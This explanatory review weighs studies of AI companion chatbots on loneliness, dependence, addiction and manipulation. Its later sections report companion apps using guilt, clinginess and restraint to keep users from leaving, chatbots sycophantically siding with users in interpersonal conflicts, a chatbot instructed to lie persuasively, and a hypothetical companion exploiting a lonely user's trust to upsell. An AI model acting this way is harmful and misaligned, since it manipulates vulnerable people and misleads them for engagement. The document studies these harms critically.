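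The two results are compatible if the relief from a conversation wears off. De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt around the time of each chat, while the Canadian researchers compared students' loneliness at the start and end of two weeks. The benefit of having a human partner may also have grown over time, because the partner was another new student at the same university, whom the participant might later meet for coffee.

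*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested whether companion chatbots affect human relationships by having 183 people either chat daily with one or play word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. People who wanted social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had more influence on their interactions with people. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

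The largest of these trials came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers varied two things at random:

- **How people talked to the chatbot:** by text, with a neutral voice, or with an engaging voice.
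- **What they talked about:** personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything they liked.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, and found no significant differences between the nine groups. They had reported some differences between conditions in the first version of the paper, released in March 2025, but the revised analysis does not support those differences.

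In one study, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were also more dependent on it.

The experiment was not designed to show that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, though news stories could easily present this result as proof. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how much to chat, and lonely participants had more reason to keep talking. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether participants would have been better or worse off without one.

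Together, the trials suggest that a few weeks of ordinary chatbot use is unlikely to have much effect on the average person's social life, but they can't rule out harm that develops more slowly. People who chat because a researcher asked them to may also react differently from people who seek out a companion on their own.

### Following people for a year

Two observational studies have followed users for much longer. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased went on to become lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use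 chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

The simplest interpretation is that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, which may then make some of them feel slightly more isolated. Folk and Dunn suggest this, but they describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The evidence is stronger for the first step, from loneliness to chatbot use, because it appeared with the more reliable measure.

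Zhang and colleagues looked directly for displacement of human connection by surveying 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveying 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the platform intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later and tended to confide in it more. This fits the idea that casual use can become more personal.

Chatbot use at the start of the study did not directly predict well-being a year later. But people who were heavily engaged with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those who were heavily engaged at follow-up had somewhat lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spending less time with people in person mainly explains the lower well-being.

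Their data support a weaker conclusion. They asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's social life had shrunk. The result would be the same if heavy users had already seen few friends before downloading the app. The effect is also tiny. A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average (heavier than that of roughly five in six users) spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and the resulting difference in well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations. That difference accounts for around 30% of the total link between intensive use and well-being, and the rest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

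The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had lower well-being at the start and used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot show what happened to the heavy users who dropped out.

### Why lonely users are hard to interpret

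Gallup's researchers could not tell whether AI companions made young people lonely or lonely young people sought them out. The second possibility, called self-selection, can make companions look more harmful than they are. Self-selection may also explain why people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being in an earlier survey of Character.AI users, summarised in *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*.

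Following people over time helps, because researchers can account for how lonely each person was at the start. It doesn't solve the problem completely, because an event such as a divorce may lead someone to chat more with an AI and also make them lonelier over the same few months.

Self-selection can also make companionship AI look helpful. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who used AI for companionship were about 1.2 points less lonely than the others on a short loneliness scale. The AI may have helped them, or older people who try a chatbot for company may be more outgoing in ways that the study's adjustments for health, household and digital circumstances missed. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't separate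 these explanations. Among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier.

Even a perfect study of short-term effects could miss a long-term one. Imagine a man who feels lonely on a Friday night. He talks to an AI companion for an hour and feels better, so he doesn't ring anyone. The same thing happens most Fridays, and after a year his friends have stopped inviting him out. A researcher who measured his loneliness before and after each chat would correctly record an improvement each time, while one who surveyed him once a year would correctly record a decline. Loneliness normally pushes people to seek company, and anything that relieves it without providing company may make them less likely to do so.

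*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (2026) proposes another way for both effects to occur in the same person, which is also a testable version of the fear about patience. A supportive chatbot may comfort a lonely student, but getting used to such low-pressure conversations may make real ones more uncomfortable, and that discomfort may make the student lonelier later.

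### People who had no one to lose

Many users reject the assumption that AI competes with good human relationships. "AI is not replacing real connection, it's replacing disappointment," one YouTube commenter wrote. An autistic commenter, after a lifetime of bullying and exploitation, found it better to feel understood by an AI "than to have no one at all". Shekhar and Mabaso found that the most direct defences of companions came from people who said others had hurt them. They could not verify these histories. Still, a chatbot can only displace time with people if the user had such time to begin with, and that argument doesn't depend on any one account.

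Some evidence fits this. In Guangzhou, users and non-users differed in loneliness by 1.6 points among people with relatively few human ties, and by 0.7 among those with relatively many. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among the loneliest. These are also correlations, so self-selection could explain them, but they suggest that an average effect may hide opposite effects on people with many friends and people with none.

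Other users say that AI helps them get along with people. In the Elon poll, 24% of those who used chatbots had rehearsed a personal encounter with one. More users said that AI had improved their social skills (18%) than said it had worsened them (9%), although most reported neither, and people are not always good judges of their own social skills. The Stanford report that Linthicum worked on recommends that companions serve as practice grounds for human connection. It is uncertain whether this practice carries over to interactions with people. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall harm to human relationships, and no overall improvement, after three weeks with a companion.

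The reply is a good answer to the fear that AI will replace time with other people, at least for those who have nobody to spend time with. It is a much weaker answer to the fear that families and institutions will stop caring. If an AI companion comforts an isolated widow, her children may feel less guilty about not visiting, and a council looking for savings may decide that she no longer needs a weekly visitor.

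## What do people mean by overreliance?

Overreliance means depending on an AI system more than is good for you. In the survey by Mathur and colleagues, 28 of the 200 participants worried about it, and the researchers grouped their answers under a single code. But a person can depend on an AI in at least three ways, which the code does not distinguish.

Emotional dependence is needing the AI for comfort or company and being distressed without it. Cognitive dependency is no longer thinking or deciding for oneself. The remaining kind is exposure to loss, which arises when someone builds part of their life around a service that a company can change or close. Take three invented answers:

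When people worry about overreliance, they may mean that someone can no longer get to sleep without talking to an AI, that people will let it decide whether they should leave their husbands, or that a user will fall apart if the company ever shuts it down.

A researcher could reasonably code all three as overreliance, but they describe different problems. A widow who chats to a companion app for ten minutes a night may see her friends and make her own decisions, yet still grieve if the app closes. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may feel no attachment to it and could easily switch to a rival. A reminder to take a break might help the man who can't sleep, but it wouldn't help the woman whose companion is about to disappear.

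Going back to the original answers would not always separate these worries, because people sometimes express them together. One participant in Mathur and colleagues' study mentioned relying on AI for emotional support and for decisions in the same phrase.

### What dependent users describe

Some of the most detailed accounts of dependence come from teenagers. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) searched the Character.AI forum on Reddit for posts with words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach". They used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to be by 13- to 17-year-olds, then checked these by hand. The final set had 318 posts by 291 users, written between January 2023 and April 2025.

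They compared the posts with six signs of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

- **Salience:** the activity dominates the person's thoughts and routines.
- **Mood modification:** they use it to change how they feel.
- **Tolerance:** they need more of it to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** they feel bad when they stop.
- **Conflict:** it clashes with their relationships, their duties or their own wishes.
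- **Relapse:** they quit and then go back.

Conflict was the most common theme. Teenagers described frustration with their own use in 60 posts (18.9%) and putting the app ahead of everything else in 40 (12.6%). Another 43 posts (13.5%) described attachment to particular bots. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, and another had skipped classes to chat. A third had given up drawing and writing fan fiction because all that effort now went to "a soulless bot".

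Those who explained why they had started using bots mostly gave emotional reasons. Coping with distress came up in 39 posts and loneliness in 24, compared with ten for creative writing and eight for entertainment. One teenager wrote "I want to have my normal brain back", meaning a brain that could handle emotions without help from bots. This is mainly emotional dependence, but it includes a fear of losing an ability, which is closer to what people mean by cognitive dependency.

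These counts can't show how common dependence is among teenagers, because the researchers searched for words associated with dependence. Teenagers who use Character.AI without problems have little reason to post about being addicted to it, and some who do have problems may not recognise them.

Adults who have used companions for a long time describe more benefits. For *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people aged 19 to 45 in mainland China who had used the same app for 7 to 18 months. They typically spent half an hour to two hours a day on it. One said the companion had taught them to joke with colleagues, and another said it had clarified what they cared about.

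All three kinds of dependence appear in the interviews too. One person retreated to the app during arguments because "it never argues back". Another would feel "as sad as if I broke up with someone" if the service stopped. The researchers also noted that relying on the AI's suggestions occasionally blurred people's judgement.

Liu and colleagues then surveyed 612 users and found that those who were more attached to their companion were less lonely and had more active social lives. This is weak evidence that attachment benefits users, because everything was measured at one time and sociable people may form attachments more easily. The attachment scale also combines feeling understood by the AI with being upset on days without it, so a high score could mean a pleasant relationship or a dependent one.

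The sample also raises doubts. The survey was supposed to include only people with at least six months of continuous use, but 38.6% of respondents reported three months or less. About a quarter said they had a PhD and 23% were over 65, which would be unusual for companion app users. The paper also attributes a quotation to an eleventh interviewee, though it reports only ten.

The AI's role may also affect how people depend on it. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 accounts of someone interacting with a companion. The researchers sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher, and looked for Griffiths' signs in what users wrote.

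When the AI acted as a romantic partner, users often described mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). They described damage to their offline relationships and personal goals more often when it acted as a coach (25%) or a guardian (19%). Perhaps a coach can disrupt people's lives more because they act on its advice. But people may also look for a coach because their lives are already in disorder, and we can't tell from the posts which explanation is right.

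Agarwal and colleagues inferred the signs from text, and no clinician assessed the users. Of the posts, 62% came from Replika's forum. The researchers took posts from the Character.AI forum only if they were above a popularity threshold, which probably favours dramatic stories. Their study also overlaps with the one on teenagers. Both papers include an almost identical account of someone who is anxious when offline and feels bad when chatting because the companion is fake, but they attribute it to different forums.

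### When a companion changes or disappears

Even people who don't use a companion app compulsively can be hurt if the company shuts it down. When the companion app Soulmate was about to close, users described the shutdown as losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding from a 2024 study by Jaime Banks.

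Users can lose a companion even if the app stays open. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined a much larger set of Reddit posts than the 2025 study, from 260 communities. A language model selected posts that seemed to be by teenagers and extracted relevant passages, which left 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts. Two of the researchers then interpreted 53 topics and grouped them into seven themes.

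One theme, covering 584 posts, is how updates, subscriptions, filters, data practices and technical failures affect people who are attached to a companion. One user kept paying for a subscription because "losing access felt unbearable". Others complained that they had to keep reminding a character of things it had forgotten. Elsewhere in the study, a user described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site down, and another said an update had left their character dead.

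Some users tried to protect themselves by copying old conversations into a new account. One used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for the whole platform. But a user who could have recreated a character on another service said "it would not feel like the same companion".

People can also lose an AI companion that was never marketed as one. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Many users objected, including some who had become attached to GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. One user wrote that the update "felt like an unwanted breakup".

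Grief alone doesn't show that someone relied on an AI too much. People grieve when a dog dies, and few would say this proves they loved the dog too much. A panic attack during an outage is stronger evidence of a problem, because it suggests that the person had no other way to stay calm. The posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues include both reactions, but they can't show how common either is. The researchers told the language model to prioritise passages about dependence and distress, so it would have passed over many users who weren't very upset.

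### When does reliance become overreliance?

Researchers who study AI as a decision aid have a fairly clear test for overreliance. They check whether people follow the AI when it is wrong. No such test exists for people who turn to AI for comfort, so Nguyen and colleagues look at the kind of reliance instead of the amount. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and to regulate one's feelings. It becomes overreliance when it is "increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing".

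On this definition, a woman who tells Replika about every bad day relies on it. She over-relies on it if she can't stop, will confide in nobody else, or lets it decide whether she is right to be angry with her sister.

To make the definition usable, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and listed 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance. They made a separate list of 35 harms, such as distress, loss of autonomy and isolation. This let them check how often the behaviours and harms occurred together, without assuming that one implied the other.

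The researchers tested the lists on conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study. After removing 41 that were purely storytelling, they had 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people coded each transcript message by message, and a code counted only if most of them agreed. Before the coders discussed their disagreements, the median Krippendorff's alpha for the 14 behaviours was 0.73, which is reasonable for such subjective judgements.

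The table gives the number of transcripts in which each behaviour appeared and the F1 score of the best automatic detector for that behaviour. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Transcripts, of 114 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | Treats the AI as a friend or partner | 58 | 0.70 |
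| Sharing private life | Discloses personal matters | 35 | 0.85 |
| Parasocial trust | Treats its personal advice as credible | 22 | 0.91 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort or relief | 16 | 0.78 |
| Emotional deference | Gives it authority over feelings or major personal decisions | 13 | 0.93 |
| Emotional contagion | Picks up or reacts to its apparent mood | 9 | 0.91 |
| Role distress | Gets upset when it steps out of its role | 8 | 0.77 |
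| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by it | 6 | 0.78 |
| Exclusivity | Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 | 0.96 |
| No need for others | Wants less human company because of it | 5 | 0 |
| Feeling less alone | Uses it to fill a gap in human contact | 4 | 1.00 |
| Identity integration | Makes it part of who they are | 3 | 0.91 |
| Attachment distress | Fears or grieves losing it | 2 | 0.96 |
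| Compulsive return | Keeps going back despite trying to stop | 1 | 0 |

At least one behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The two most common behaviours are treating a companion as a companion and telling it about one's life, which is how most people would expect to use the product, so the first figure does not show that 63% of these users over-relied on AI. The list also includes feeling less alone, although De Freitas and colleagues measured relief from loneliness as a benefit. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that no single behaviour establishes a problem.

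The rarer behaviours are better evidence of the three kinds of dependence. Emotional dependence appeared in 14% of transcripts. Deference, the closest behaviour to cognitive dependency, appeared in 11%, but it covers only emotional and personal judgements, not tasks such as writing essays. Distress about losing the AI appeared in two transcripts, but exposure to loss may rarely show up in ordinary conversations because users have little reason to mention it until something changes.

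Dependence was also very uneven. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

The link between overreliance and harm is weaker than it first appears. Harm often occurred alongside the behaviours, but dependency and attachment were themselves counted as harms and made up about a fifth of the harms found, so some of the overlap is built into the definitions. Other harms are debatable. For example, one woman asked a dating-coach chatbot why she always felt like crying about her own infidelity, and the researchers counted her sadness as a harm even though the chatbot had not caused it.

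Nguyen and colleagues tested three openly available language models as detectors, using several kinds of instructions. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions met their standard. No combination detected the other two, compulsive return and reduced need for other people. These are among the behaviours that worry people most, but the transcripts contained only six examples of the two in total.

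Emotional dependence would be harder to detect reliably in real conversations because it is rarer there. One message in five in the tests showed the behaviour in question, but only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full transcripts showed emotional dependence. If a detector found 80% of dependent messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, 80% of the messages it flagged in the tests would be correct, compared with less than 20% in the full transcripts.

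The data also provide little evidence of change over time, which matters because the definition includes reliance that is *increasingly* intense. Among the donors whose files had usable dates, the median chat history covered about two and a half hours. A history that short can show someone asking a chatbot for comfort, but not whether they ask more often than they did last year.

### Do the people who worry depend on AI?

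In a survey called the Public Record, Anthropic (2026) found that 56% of nearly 52,000 Americans worried about cognitive dependency, described in the survey as AI leaving people unable to think for themselves. Only job loss worried more people. Respondents were also asked how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about it.

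These figures imply that roughly a quarter of Americans would feel significant disruption, and that more than half of that group are not worried about dependency. Anthropic concludes that cognitive dependency is so far mostly a fear about the future.

The comparison shows that the people who are worried and the people who would be disrupted by losing AI are largely different. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone has stopped thinking for themselves, because the question about disruption comes closer to measuring how much people would lose without AI than whether they depend on it to think. A programmer who would lose a day's work without AI might still reason well, as might an accountant who would be disrupted by losing her spreadsheets. A student who has forgotten how to structure an argument might expect no disruption until the next exam.

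Of people who never use AI at work, 62% worried about dependency, compared with 46% of those who use it there every day. Daily users may have learned that the fear is exaggerated, or the people who worried most may have decided not to start using AI.

Many people who worry about overreliance are probably worried about someone else. Teachers and other educators were among the most worried occupational groups in the Public Record survey. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, 17% raised cognitive atrophy as a harm, and nearly half of these had seen it firsthand. Educators were at least two and a half times as likely as the average interviewee to have seen it, presumably in their students. Some users noticed it in themselves, including a heavy user who said "I don't think as much as I used to". Only 4% of people in skilled trades had seen it in anyone, although 45% said AI had helped them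 learn.

Anthropic reports that interviewees who value emotional support from AI are three times more likely to fear becoming dependent on it. The published percentages match this figure if the comparison is with all interviewees, since roughly 37% of those who valued emotional support also raised dependence, compared with 12% overall. The ratio is closer to five if the comparison is with people who did not mention emotional support, about 7% of whom raised dependence.

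Neither ratio shows that comfort from AI makes people dependent. Someone who uses Claude to get through a bereavement will talk about feelings for much of the interview, and so has more chances to mention both comfort and dependence. The order of the interviewer's questions may also have encouraged people to mention both. Anthropic replies that the order should have affected every topic equally, whereas the overlap between benefit and harm ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the level expected by chance. This variation is a fair reason to think the link is real, but it doesn't show what causes it.

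One plausible explanation is that people who get comfort from a chatbot can see how they might come to need it. A user in South Korea talked to Claude more when a friendship became strained, and the friendship ended. The user told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you".

### Is it an addiction?

Many of the teenagers on Reddit called themselves addicted. Namvarpour and colleagues mostly avoid the word, although they used Griffiths' signs of addiction to organise the posts. They note that other scholars object to calling frequent use of technology an addiction, because the usual questionnaires borrow from research on drugs and alcohol, and because heavy use is not harmful unless it causes distress or gets in the way of someone's life. They acknowledge that the addiction model may have oversimplified the emotions in their data.

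The researchers' own counts give some support to the objection. Even among posts they found by searching for words like "addict", only 15 described a relapse, 13 described casual use that had grown into something more serious, and five described needing more of the app to stay satisfied. The withdrawal category is especially doubtful. Five posts were about thinking of the chatbots after quitting, but 22 were about being upset by updates or restrictions. A teenager whose favourite character has been deleted is reacting to a loss that someone else caused, which is different from feeling ill after giving something up. People choose what to put in a post, though, so a sign that few mention may still be common.

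Some teenagers also stopped without much struggle once they had company. In 18 posts, use fell after the writer made friends, started a relationship or became busy with other things. This suggests that the chatbot had been making up for something missing from their lives. But they could still have been addicted, since a new relationship can also help people give up drinking.

A teenager who sleeps badly, skips classes and keeps failing to quit has a problem, with or without a diagnosis. In the 2026 study, Namvarpour and colleagues draw on earlier work that separates frequent use from problematic use by its consequences, such as loss of control and giving up activities the person values. By that standard, hours alone are little help in judging whether use is problematic. Fang and colleagues' trial could not settle whether heavy use is harmful, because participants chose how much to chat. One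 teenager who spent a lot of time on Character.AI asked, "if it brings me joy, is it actually a bad thing?" The answer depends on what the time is replacing and on whether the teenager could stop.

Someone still has to judge which consequences count. Nguyen and colleagues warn that labels such as overreliance can contain assumptions about how people should seek support, which is a particular problem for people with few alternatives. If an app wrongly flags a conversation, it might interrupt a relationship that is helping someone.

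The word "addiction" also suggests that the treatment is to take the chatbot away. In November 2025, Character.AI began to restrict open-ended chat for users under 18. Many teenagers reacted with confusion and distress, and experts warned that sudden removal could harm those who relied on the bots for daily support. A ban that protects some teenagers from emotional dependence may therefore expose others to loss. Namvarpour and colleagues prefer to make it easier for users to leave by choice, with conversations that end naturally and can be saved. This would be little help to teenagers who have already deleted and reinstalled the app several times.

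## What kinds of manipulation do people fear?

In the survey by Mathur and colleagues, 20 of the 200 participants worried about manipulation. The researchers counted them under a single code, but people who fear manipulation can have very different manipulators in mind.

Some people suspect the company behind a chatbot of manipulation, since a chatbot that seems fond of its users can sell them subscriptions and keep them talking. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of companion users wrote that AI was good at making them feel cared for because "That's what it is paid to do". Others worry about chatbots that flatter people and agree with them. Another respondent called AI dangerous because "it validates almost every feeling or idea". In that case there may be no manipulator, since a chatbot can learn to agree with people without anyone planning it.

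People also fear outsiders, such as scammers and propagandists, who could use AI to spread falsehoods. The participant in Mathur and colleagues' survey who wrote about "bad actors" thought they would do this to "enrich or empower a select group of people". The AI itself could also manipulate people if it had aims of its own. When Mathur and colleagues asked about the most advanced AI participants knew of, 34% agreed that it acts with purpose and follows its own intentions, while 35% disagreed.

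Some people who have relationships with AI companions also have these fears. *The Real Her?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 14 young adults in China, held in the summer of 2024. The study recruited women who said they were in a romantic or intimate relationship with an AI. Two of them thought that constant reassurance could become manipulative, whether or not anyone intended it. Another said "bad actors" might take over a companion and use it for financial scams, or to push mentally ill users towards something dangerous. A 22-year-old student compared manipulative AI to an unethical counsellor. She thought the manipulation might come from the developers or, if AI ever became autonomous, from the AI itself.

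All four fears came up in just 14 interviews, but only one or two people voiced each. The interviewers asked about privacy, security and becoming too immersed, which may have prompted some of the answers.

### Companions that won't let people leave

The most direct evidence about companies comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. De Freitas also led the experiments in which companions relieved loneliness. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or simply close the app. Across three sets of conversations, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and most of these apps make money by keeping people there.

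The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

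To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply, in part | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed |
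|---|---|---|---|
| Saying it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving hurts the AI | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds |
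| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – |
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, but that is relative to people who hardly stayed at all after an ordinary farewell. The most effective tactic, hinting that there was more to say, kept people about 80 seconds longer.

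People's questionnaire answers suggested that they kept reading after the hint out of curiosity, not enjoyment, and that anger led them to write back to the other replies. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of these, people repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

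These results probably overstate how long the tactics would keep someone talking who needed to leave. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so many may not have particularly wanted to go. The study also didn't measure whether people came back more often or spent more money, which would matter more to a company than an extra minute of conversation.

It is also unclear how much of this the companies intended. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A boyfriend character may cling because the user who wrote it wanted it to be possessive. The most effective tactic was also only the fourth most common, though one might expect it to be the most common if companies had carefully tuned their apps to hold people's attention. But a company still decides what its characters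 may say to someone who is leaving, and Flourish shows that a companion can say goodbye without using these tactics.

The audit also covers only a small part of social AI. De Freitas and colleagues did not test ChatGPT or any other general assistant, but in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI.

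### Flattery in personal advice

The evidence on flattery does cover general chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people ask AI for advice about their lives. They looked for replies that endorse what the user has done, even if the reply contradicts what the user says. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong", a chatbot can flatter them by saying they didn't.

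The researchers gave 11 leading AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. In one example, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

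In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that sided with the user or one that did not.

People who had talked to the flattering version then rated themselves, on seven-point scales, about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in the version published in *Science*, which covers three experiments and 2,405 people.

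The half-point difference is modest and reflects only what people said they would do. The experiment cannot show whether the flattering chatbot hardened people's views or the other version talked some of them into apologising. The researchers also found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which is a plausible reason for the difference.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery influenced people whether the AI's reply sounded warm and human or more like a machine.

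Models can also learn to flatter users without anyone planning it, because companies train them partly on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings to answers that side with them. A company comes closer to manipulation if it notices the flattery and leaves it alone because it brings people back. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to fix the problem.

Some users want a chatbot that takes their side. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 55% of companion users agreed that AI validates their feelings, while 35% said it agreed with them too much. One of Zhang and Li's interviewees disliked advice and just wanted someone to listen, but another complained that her companion "never challenges me". Telling someone that their anger is understandable is different from telling them they were right to act on it, and Cheng and colleagues measured only the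 second.

### Why a trusted companion might persuade better

Flattery and clingy goodbyes work on people who have only just met a chatbot. Many people fear something slower, in which a companion gains their trust and then uses it. Suppose a woman starts talking to a companion every night after her divorce:

1. She tells it things that she tells nobody else, including that Sunday evenings are the worst.
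2. The app stores what she says, so it now holds a profile of her fears and habits.
3. She comes to trust the companion, because it is kind and seems to want nothing from her.
4. One Sunday evening, it suggests that she upgrade her subscription so that they can talk for longer.

There is good evidence that people confide in AI. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. One of the Chinese interviewees valued that it was available at two in the morning, when her boyfriend and friends might not be.

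The profile is less certain because it depends on what the company keeps and what people withhold. Some of Zhang and Li's interviewees hid their real names and details of their work or finances. That protects them from some harms, but a companion app can still detect that the woman is lonely on Sundays without having her surname.

Tailoring an argument to a person seems to help persuade them. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a paper on AI sales agents, cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was as persuasive as a human when it personalised its arguments.

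Many users also trust their companions. In the same survey, 46% trusted AI's information and advice a lot or completely, and 36% agreed that it cares about their well-being. A 32-year-old interviewee in China called her AI her closest friend and said the relationship was "free from personal interests", although the company that runs the AI has interests of its own.

Affection does not always produce trust, however. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study that used synthetic conversations, people liked and trusted a chatbot less when it claimed to have a relationship with the user. These people had no history with the chatbot, and someone who has talked to a companion for a year might react differently. The paper on sales agents also cites an experiment in which purchases fell by more than 79% when the seller disclosed that it was an AI. People are evidently wary of a machine that is selling something,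 though they may be less wary of one they already confide in.

Knowing about AI may not protect people much from being persuaded by it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment on whether a chatbot's warmth and its use of personal context could shift people's confidence in experts. Participants who knew more about AI trusted the chatbot's competence less, but there was no clear sign that it persuaded them any less.

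The request at a vulnerable moment is the step with the least evidence. De Freitas and colleagues repeated their farewell experiment with 1,160 people, who chatted for either five or fifteen minutes. The chatbot's hint that it had more to say worked equally well in both groups, so it doesn't depend on a relationship. Appeals to guilt might depend on one. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed in the first experiment, but few people feel guilty about leaving someone they have just met. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which some long-term users put their chatbot's needs before their own.

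None of these experiments followed people through all four steps. Each step is plausible, and most have some support, but it is still unknown how much more a companion could get from someone after a year than after an afternoon.

### Outsiders, and AI with aims of its own

Giving a chatbot a hidden aim takes only a few sentences, and a scammer could write instructions much like those used in one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). The researchers told a chatbot to persuade people of a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. They allowed it to lie and told it to build rapport and be "casual, and conversational".

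An outsider might not have to break into an app to manipulate its users. Character.AI lets users publish characters that other people can talk to, so someone could create a charming one that recommends a fraudulent investment. This example is hypothetical. The persuasion experiments show that a chatbot can argue effectively for whatever it is instructed to support, but they don't measure how often outsiders have used companions in this way.

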